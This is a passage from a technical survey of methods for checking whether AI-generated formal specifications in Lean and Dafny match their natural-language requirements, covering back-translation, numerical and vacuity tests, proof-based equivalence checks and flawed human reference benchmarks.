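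The method used about 2.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as the round trip, and 1.4 times as many as accepting the most common meaning. Most of the extra tokens come from describing the new languages in the prompts.

A disagreement between the languages can also reveal an ambiguous requirement. One task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but doesn't specify the result when the word to be rotated is empty. For that case, eight of Qwen's ten specifications in one language required False, while all ten in the other required True. Repeated attempts in only one language would have mostly or entirely agreed, so the ambiguity could have gone unnoticed. A person who saw both results could decide what the program should do.

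### Programs that translate or test by fixed rules

The back-translator could be a program with fixed rules instead of a language model. Amrollahi and colleagues mention this option for any translation in their loop, although they used language models for all of them. For Lean, such a program would parse the specification and print a set English phrase for each operation. Given the bank's `new = old - withdrawal`, it could always print "the old balance minus the withdrawal, or 0 if the withdrawal is larger". Its output would not be influenced by famous theorems or by what the specification was probably meant to express.

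The program's rules can still be wrong. If the programmer thinks Lean's minus sign means ordinary subtraction, the program will hide the error in every specification that uses it. But an expert can check the rule once, whereas a language model's reading can change from one specification to the next. The program's English will probably be long and stiff, which makes the judge's task harder. Having a language model polish it would bring back the risk the program was meant to remove.

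Mei and Douglas use a related idea in their numerical test, which translates a Lean theorem into a calculation instead of English. The program matches each Lean function with a function in mpmath, a Python library for high-precision arithmetic. It then chooses sample values and checks whether the theorem holds for them. If the theorem fails for any of them, the Lean statement is false, so either the translation into Lean is wrong or the source was false.

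Where the test applied, its warnings were usually correct. In ProofNet, it flagged 85 of the 204 statements that an earlier audit had labelled incorrect, and no others. It also flagged 41 of the 245 *Beyond Compilation* statements that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and all 41 contained a real defect, usually in the source. In a third collection, from research projects, four of 12 warnings were false alarms because the program matched some of the projects' data structures with the wrong calculation, which is the kind of mistake a rule-based translator makes.

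The test still relies partly on language models. The published costs include 3,961 paid API calls for numerical tests of 1,539 statements, presumably to models that helped prepare the calculations. A model could misread a statement at that step. The test cost about 20 cents per statement, compared with 7 cents for back-translation.

It also relies on the requirement being a true claim. A bank's request for a certain balance is neither true nor false, so checking a software specification requires running it on examples and comparing the results with what people want, as Monty partly does.

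For theorems that already have a proof, Mei and Douglas use Lean itself to look for contradictory assumptions. Their vacuity test replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If Lean still accepts the proof, the proof didn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. This test could catch the flaw in the earlier specification of "distinct" numbers, whose assumption can never hold.

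In their own project, the test caught an error that models from several families had missed. The source lists certain zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics, in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version requires their real parts to increase instead. No such list can exist, because some of the zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none of them can come first. The statement passed the round trip with Gemini and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also accepted it when they compared it with the source directly. A literal back-translation would have mentioned real parts where the source mentions absolute values, so either Gemini's back-translation left out the difference or GPT-5.5 overlooked it.

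The vacuity test gives many false alarms when there is no proof to rerun, because it can then only flag statements that a trivial proof settles, and some correct statements are trivial. Ten of its 11 warnings about accepted *Beyond Compilation* statements were false alarms.

Lean can also replace the judge when there are two formal statements to compare. *Beyond Compilation* took 350 pairs of accepted formalizations, each pair written for the same source statement, and searched for proofs that each version implies the other. Lean confirmed that 219 pairs were equivalent. The other 131 remained undecided, because a failed search doesn't prove a difference. All the formalizations came from the same agent with different tools, so even versions proved equivalent may contain the same mistake.

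| Method | Errors it avoids | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based back-translation | Guesses at the intended meaning; familiar readings of symbols, if the rules are right | Wrong rules; copied names; missing conditions that the judge overlooks |
| Numerical test | Accepting a false theorem because it looks right | Theorems that are true but too weak; errors at untested values; wrong matches between functions |
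| Vacuity test | Overlooking contradictory assumptions that the proof relies on | Wrong statements whose assumptions are consistent |
| Proof of equivalence | Misreading either formal statement | A mistake that both statements contain |

### The missing experiment

To measure the effect of a different back-translator, researchers would have to test every pairing of formalizer and back-translator from at least two model families. Models from each family would formalize the same requirements, and experts would decide which specifications are wrong without help from the models under test. Models from each family would then translate all the specifications back without seeing the requirements, and with neutral names in place of descriptive ones. A person or a model from a third family would compare the translations with the requirements. A rule-based program could serve as an additional back-translator.

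Suppose the experiment gives these invented false-pass rates:

| Formalizer that made the errors | Back-translator from family A | Back-translator from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 40% | 25% |
| Family B | 30% | 25% |

For A's errors, switching from A to B lowers the false-pass rate by 15 points. But B is also the better reader of its own errors, so some of the 15 points reflect skill. Comparing the same-family pairs with the mixed pairs separates the two effects, provided that skill shifts the rates by the same amount for both sets of errors:

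```
same-family effect = ½ × [(40 + 25) − (25 + 30)] = 5 points
```

The experiment would also need faithful specifications, because a back-translator that garbles everything produces few false passes. The researchers should record whether each false pass came from an inaccurate back-translation or an oversight by the judge, since only an inaccurate back-translation can result from a shared misreading.

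Finding enough natural errors would be the main difficulty. With 200 wrong specifications per family, the standard error of the same-family effect would be about 2.4 points if the two back-translators' results differed on a quarter of them, so an effect of 5 points would be barely detectable. In *Beyond Compilation*, the review found errors in only 0.5% of the compiling outputs from GPT-6 Astra and 1.4% of those from Claude Opus 5.5. The true rates may be higher because nobody reviewed the accepted outputs, but at 1.4% it would take more than 14,000 formalizations to collect 200 errors. Harder requirements or weaker models would reduce that number.

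Mei and Douglas come closest to this experiment. They used the *Beyond Compilation* statements, which a GPT-5.2 agent apparently wrote, and had Gemini translate them back and GPT-5.5 judge them. At their reported rate, repeating the back-translations with a GPT model would cost about $23 for all 351 statements. *Beyond Compilation* also ran its agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-5.2, so formalizations of the same requirements by other model families already exist.

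The expert labels would be the expensive part. In Mei and Douglas's version, GPT-5.2's scores determine which statements count as wrong, so every statement counted as wrong has an error that a GPT model detected. If GPT-5.2 both made an error and missed it, the statement is labeled "correct" unless a later test happened to expose the error, and these missed errors are the ones the experiment most needs.

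## Do human-written references or human readers supply independent evidence?

People can help check a specification by writing a correct formal version in advance, called a *reference formalization*, or by examining the one the model wrote. A reference formalization makes the back-translator unnecessary, because a program can compare it directly with the model's version.

For the bank's requirement, a person might write the reference `new + withdrawal = old`, and the formalizer might write `new = old - withdrawal`, both with natural numbers. If the old balance is 2, the withdrawal is 3 and the new balance is 0, the formalizer's version is true because Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers. The reference is false because 0 + 3 is not 2. This case proves that the two statements are not equivalent, regardless of how any model interprets the minus sign.

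### Proving each statement from the other

*Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a comparison method called BEq. One example compares two versions of a theorem about finite groups with an even number of elements. One version expresses "even" as `Even (card G)`, and the other requires the number of elements to leave remainder 0 when divided by 2. BEq has a language model write a short proof of each version, assuming the other. Lean checks both proofs, so the model can't get a pair accepted by misreading a symbol. On 200 pairs labelled by experts, 90.5% of BEq's verdicts were right, and all 19 errors were equivalent pairs that it rejected.

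In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) replaced the model with a fixed series of proof strategies, called BEq+. They tested it on ProofNetVerif, a collection of 3,752 Lean statements written by language models. Each statement comes with a reference for the same problem and a human verdict on whether the statement is faithful. BEq+ accepted 48.3% of the 1,142 faithful statements, and 98.0% of the statements it accepted were faithful. These figures imply that it also accepted about 11 of the 2,610 unfaithful statements, or 0.4%.

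That gives a likelihood ratio of about 115, compared with only 1.3 to 3.3 for same-model round trips on natural errors. The errors in ProofNetVerif are also natural, but the comparison is not quite fair because they came from models of 2024 and earlier and may have been easier to detect. Even so, a match with a good reference is much stronger evidence than a passed round trip.

### What a failed or successful proof means

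BEq+ rejected just over half of the faithful statements. A rejection means only that it found no proof, and a better search might have found one. *SemantEq* tested this on 407 equivalent pairs with its own search program. The program accepted 266 pairs, and giving it 8.9 times as much computing time added at most three. GPT-5.6 Sol proved equivalence for 75 of the 141 pairs that the program had rejected. Showing that two statements differ requires a counterexample, as in the bank example, or a proof that they are not equivalent.

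A successful proof can mislead too, because any two proven theorems imply each other. Lean's library contains proofs that 5 is prime and that the square root of 2 is irrational, so a prover can "derive" either fact from the other by ignoring the assumption and using the library's proof. A stronger prover can do this for more pairs, which makes the check weaker. With prompts that asked only for proofs that compile, GPT-5.6 Sol proved both directions for 43 to 45 of 104 pairs that the researchers had judged to state different things.

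*SemantEq* therefore restricts which proofs count. A proof may rearrange the logic, rewrite a phrase using an equation or equivalence from the library, change variables, or weaken a claim. A program inspects the finished proof and rejects it if it doesn't really use the other statement. With this audit, none of the 104 pairs passed, while 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs did. The test somewhat favours the method, because the researchers chose most of the 104 pairs for review on the grounds that their own tools had not accepted them. But their search program also accepted none of 832 pairs marked wrong in the original human labels, while BEq+ accepted eight.

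Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, with a tool called ACE. It matches the variables of the two statements, then compares assumptions with assumptions and conclusions with conclusions. If there are no assumptions, it compares the two sides of each equation or inequality. ACE can return "inconclusive" when it can't settle a comparison.

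The table shows results on ProofNetVerif. The 787 faithful pairs are those labeled equivalent both originally and in a new review. The 2,236 wrong pairs are those originally labeled wrong. Aesop is an automated prover for Lean. LeanScorer, the check from *Mathesis* that compares conditions one by one, uses no reference.

| Check | Faithful accepted | Faithful rejected | Faithful undecided | Wrong accepted |
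|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE with Aesop | 56.5% | 31.8% | 11.7% | 0.1% |
| ACE with GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.6% | 31.9% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| BEq+, original strategies | 60.7% | 39.3% | none | 0.1% |
| BEq+ with GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.9% | 31.1% | none | 0.7% |
| LeanScorer with GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.4% | 18.6% | none | 5.1% |

Adding GPT-5.6 Luna to BEq+ raised the number of wrong pairs it accepted from 2 to 16. BEq+'s tendency to accept wrong pairs was much clearer on 50 pairs of unrelated but provable statements, where it accepted 94% to 96% and ACE accepted none. On another 50 pairs, which differed by one small change in meaning, LeanScorer accepted 42% and ACE accepted none.

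ACE's certificate of inequivalence proves only that a pair fails ACE's own standard, which is stricter than faithfulness. ACE issued this certificate for nearly a third of the faithful pairs, mostly because their structure differed. For example, "if P, then Q" and "if not Q, then not P" are logically equivalent, but ACE can reject the pair because the assumption and the conclusion have changed places.

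### Half the references in one benchmark were wrong

All these comparisons treat the reference as correct. As *SemantEq* acknowledges, a specification that repeats a mistake in the reference still passes. How often that happens depends on how often people make mistakes when writing references and on whether models make the same ones.

Sosso and colleagues give the best evidence on both points in their audit of CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming tasks with human-written Lean specifications. Three AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, each wrote a specification from the English description and then tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. If an agent concluded that no proof was possible, it had to argue why, for example with a counterexample. The audit found 80 of the 161 references wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. One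 reference describes decryption when the task asks for an encryption function, and another specifies the smallest prime number instead of the largest.

These mistakes mainly caused the benchmark to reject good specifications. Over several runs, Claude wrote a valid specification for 159 of the 161 tasks but proved equivalence with the reference for only 67. Claude judged which specifications were valid, and the researchers inspected its work. Even on the 80 tasks where the audit found no flaw, Claude wrote a valid specification for 78 and proved equivalence for 65. The 13 tasks with a valid specification but no equivalence proof have descriptions that allow more than one reading. For instance, it may be unclear whether items selected from a list must stay in their original order.

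False passes were rare. There were 81 tasks with a flaw that could produce a false pass, including one with a faulty helper definition. Each of the three agents attempted these tasks under two prompts, making 486 attempts. An agent proved its specification equivalent to the reference in only five of them. Three of those specifications repeated the reference's mistake, and two used the faulty helper. An additional run with Claude produced two more matches, in which both Claude's specification and the reference had requirements that no program could meet for some input. Two impossible specifications are logically equivalent even if their requirements differ.

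A false-pass rate of about 1% suggests that people and models make largely different mistakes here. This fits the finding reported earlier that the people mostly made mistakes with Lean's notation, while Claude mostly left out conditions. Independent mistakes in a reference make a check reject faithful specifications but add few false passes.

The true rate of shared mistakes is probably higher, because the audit found flaws mainly through disagreement. If an agent's specification contained the same mistake as the reference, the agent could prove the two equivalent, and the audit would normally record a success. The researchers found the faulty helper only by inspecting Claude's work by hand. Writing a program doesn't reliably expose a bad specification either, because Claude wrote programs for 34 of the 81 flawed tasks and proved that they met the reference.

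Errors are common in other collections too:

- Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries (31.8%) in the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, and published corrections.
- *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports that some formal statements in miniF2F, a set of competition problems, are easier than the original problems, while others have missing brackets or use the wrong library function.
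- Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, built a collection of 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for the Rust language. They inspected a random sample and judged about 9% to be too weak and another 15% poorly translated.

The figures from Bursuc and colleagues come only from tasks that a model had solved, so weak specifications may be overrepresented because they are easier to satisfy. Language models had also translated many of the specifications from one formal language to another, so people did not make all of these mistakes. But *ReForm* (2025) concludes from its own benchmark that formalization "challenges even human experts".

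### When the model may have seen the reference

A match is also weaker evidence if the reference was in the formalizer's training data. The formalizer may then reproduce the reference instead of translating the requirement, in which case the proof of equivalence shows only that it reproduced the reference correctly. Its score would be little evidence of how well it translates requirements whose references it wasn't trained on.

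To avoid this kind of contamination, Poiroux and colleagues didn't use ProofNet to test models trained on data from the Lean Workbook model, which had itself been trained on miniF2F and ProofNet. They instead used RLM25, a set of 619 statements from six research projects, all of which became public after the training cutoffs of the models they tested.

CLEVER was public before the models in the audit were released. Sosso and colleagues argue that a model that had memorized the references would have reproduced their mistakes, whereas the agents usually rejected them. They also tested GPT-5.1, whose stated knowledge cutoff predates CLEVER's publication. In a random sample of 16 tasks, it identified seven of the nine flawed references. This is good evidence that the flaws are real, but the models may still have recalled some of the correct references, which would have made equivalence easier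 to achieve.

Most new requirements have no human-written reference. A person who writes one has already produced the specification, and the model's version serves as a check on the person's. That check can be worthwhile, as the 80 mistakes in CLEVER show, but it saves no expert labour. References are more useful for measuring how often a formalizer makes mistakes, which gives the odds that a specification is faithful before any further check.

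### Reading a back-translation

A person who can't read Lean or Dafny can still compare a requirement with its back-translation. That person replaces the judge but still depends on the back-translator to reveal any error.

Research on ordinary translation gives some idea of how well people do this. Oksanen summarizes several studies of people who used machine translation:

- In a study of 52 users, people grew more confident when they had back-translations, but they did not produce better translations.
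- In a study of physicians, back-translation revealed a critical error in a high-risk medication instruction more often than an automatic quality estimate did.
- In a third study, English speakers who knew no Spanish decided whether Spanish translations were fit to share. Of four kinds of help, back-translation improved their decisions the most and led to the least over-reliance. Explanations written by a language model led to more over-reliance.

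The results may differ because the tasks differed. A back-translation can show that something is wrong without showing how to fix it, so it may be more useful for deciding whether to use a translation than for improving one. The physicians also knew enough medicine to recognize a dangerous instruction. Similarly, a bank employee who reads "or 0 if the withdrawal is larger" can object without knowing Lean.

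That depends on the back-translation revealing the problem. Oksanen also cites a pilot study in which users trusted fluent but wrong translations more than clumsy ones, and language models usually write fluently even when they are wrong. None of these studies tested a back-translator trained on the documents it was checking. In Oksanen's own experiment, such a back-translator hid about a third of the planted errors. The studies also involved human languages, so they don't show how people would handle a back-translated specification.

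### Reading the specification itself

An expert who reads the formal text needs no back-translator, and can reach very different verdicts from an automated judge. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* reports that an automated judge accepted 97.5% of the formalizations of one set of problems by the formalizer Herald, but human evaluators accepted only 62.7%. The judge must therefore have accepted at least 93% of the formalizations that people rejected. The gap was much smaller for another formalizer, Kimina, where the judge accepted 98.4% and people accepted 90.6%.

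Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Poiroux and colleagues evaluated every prediction twice for ProofNetVerif, but when Yu and colleagues reviewed 1,127 of the pairs labelled faithful, they disputed 340 (30%). The *SemantEq* review changed 102 of 471 such labels (22%). In both reviews, a language model helped with the first pass and people checked its work.

The original labels and the reviews disagree partly because the labels record whether the model's statement matches the English, while the reviews record whether it matches the reference. In one disputed pair, the claim is that 8 divides n² − 1, for every odd natural number n in the reference and for every odd integer n in the model's statement. If the English mentions only "odd numbers", a reader could reasonably accept both.

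Experts can also share a model's misreading, as most of the reviewers in *Beyond Compilation* did with the `HasSum` statement. An expert reads the statement independently of the back-translator, but both may assume that a familiar-looking name has its usual meaning.

### Questions about concrete cases

People can also judge examples without reading the formal text or a back-translation. Monty, the Java specification tool described earlier, uses this approach when two plausible candidates remain. It selects the best-scoring candidate that holds on all its generated tests and the best-scoring one that does not. It then looks for a concrete case on which they differ and asks the user whether the intended specification should hold there.

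In the list-insertion example, the two candidates differ when the inserted element is null. Both candidates' back-translations received a perfect score, so comparing the back-translations with the requirement could not distinguish the candidates. The user only has to decide whether a list that correctly stores null meets the requirement. Running the specifications then shows which candidate matches the user's answer, so no model has to interpret `equals`.

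The back-translator still affects which candidates reach this stage, because Monty discards those whose back-translations score too low. A larger limitation is that a question can only separate candidates that differ. If every candidate for the sorting task omits the same-elements condition, no difference among them would prompt the tool to ask whether an empty list is an acceptable output. Liu and colleagues simulated the user with a program that knew the correct specification. A real user might misunderstand a question or have no firm view about null, so the results show how well the method can work when the answers are correct, but not how often people would answer correctly.

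*Specification Construction Using Behaviours, Equivalences, and SMT Solvers* (2013) describes an older method that starts from possible behaviours rather than a model's candidates. An algorithm groups the behaviours into classes, and the user accepts or rejects one representative of each. The specification then allows exactly the classes that the user accepted.

Suppose, in an invented example, that two properties define the classes for sorting: whether the output is in ascending order, and whether it has the same elements as the input. For the input 3, 1, the user might see these four outputs:

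| Output | Ascending | Same elements | User's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | yes | yes | accept |
| empty list | yes | no | reject |
| 3, 1 | no | yes | reject |
| 2, 1 | no | no | reject |

The answers produce a specification with both conditions, even if every language model would have left one out. But somebody must first think of the same-elements property. Without it, 1, 3 and the empty list fall into the same class, and the user may see only the first. The number of questions can also grow quickly, since ten yes-or-no properties give up to 1,024 classes.

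A tool could ask fewer questions by covering only cases where formal languages are known to surprise people. For example, whenever a Lean specification subtracts natural numbers, a simple program could ask what should happen if the second number is larger. The bank's employee would then have to consider a withdrawal of 3 from a balance of 2, even if every model had misread the minus sign in the same way.
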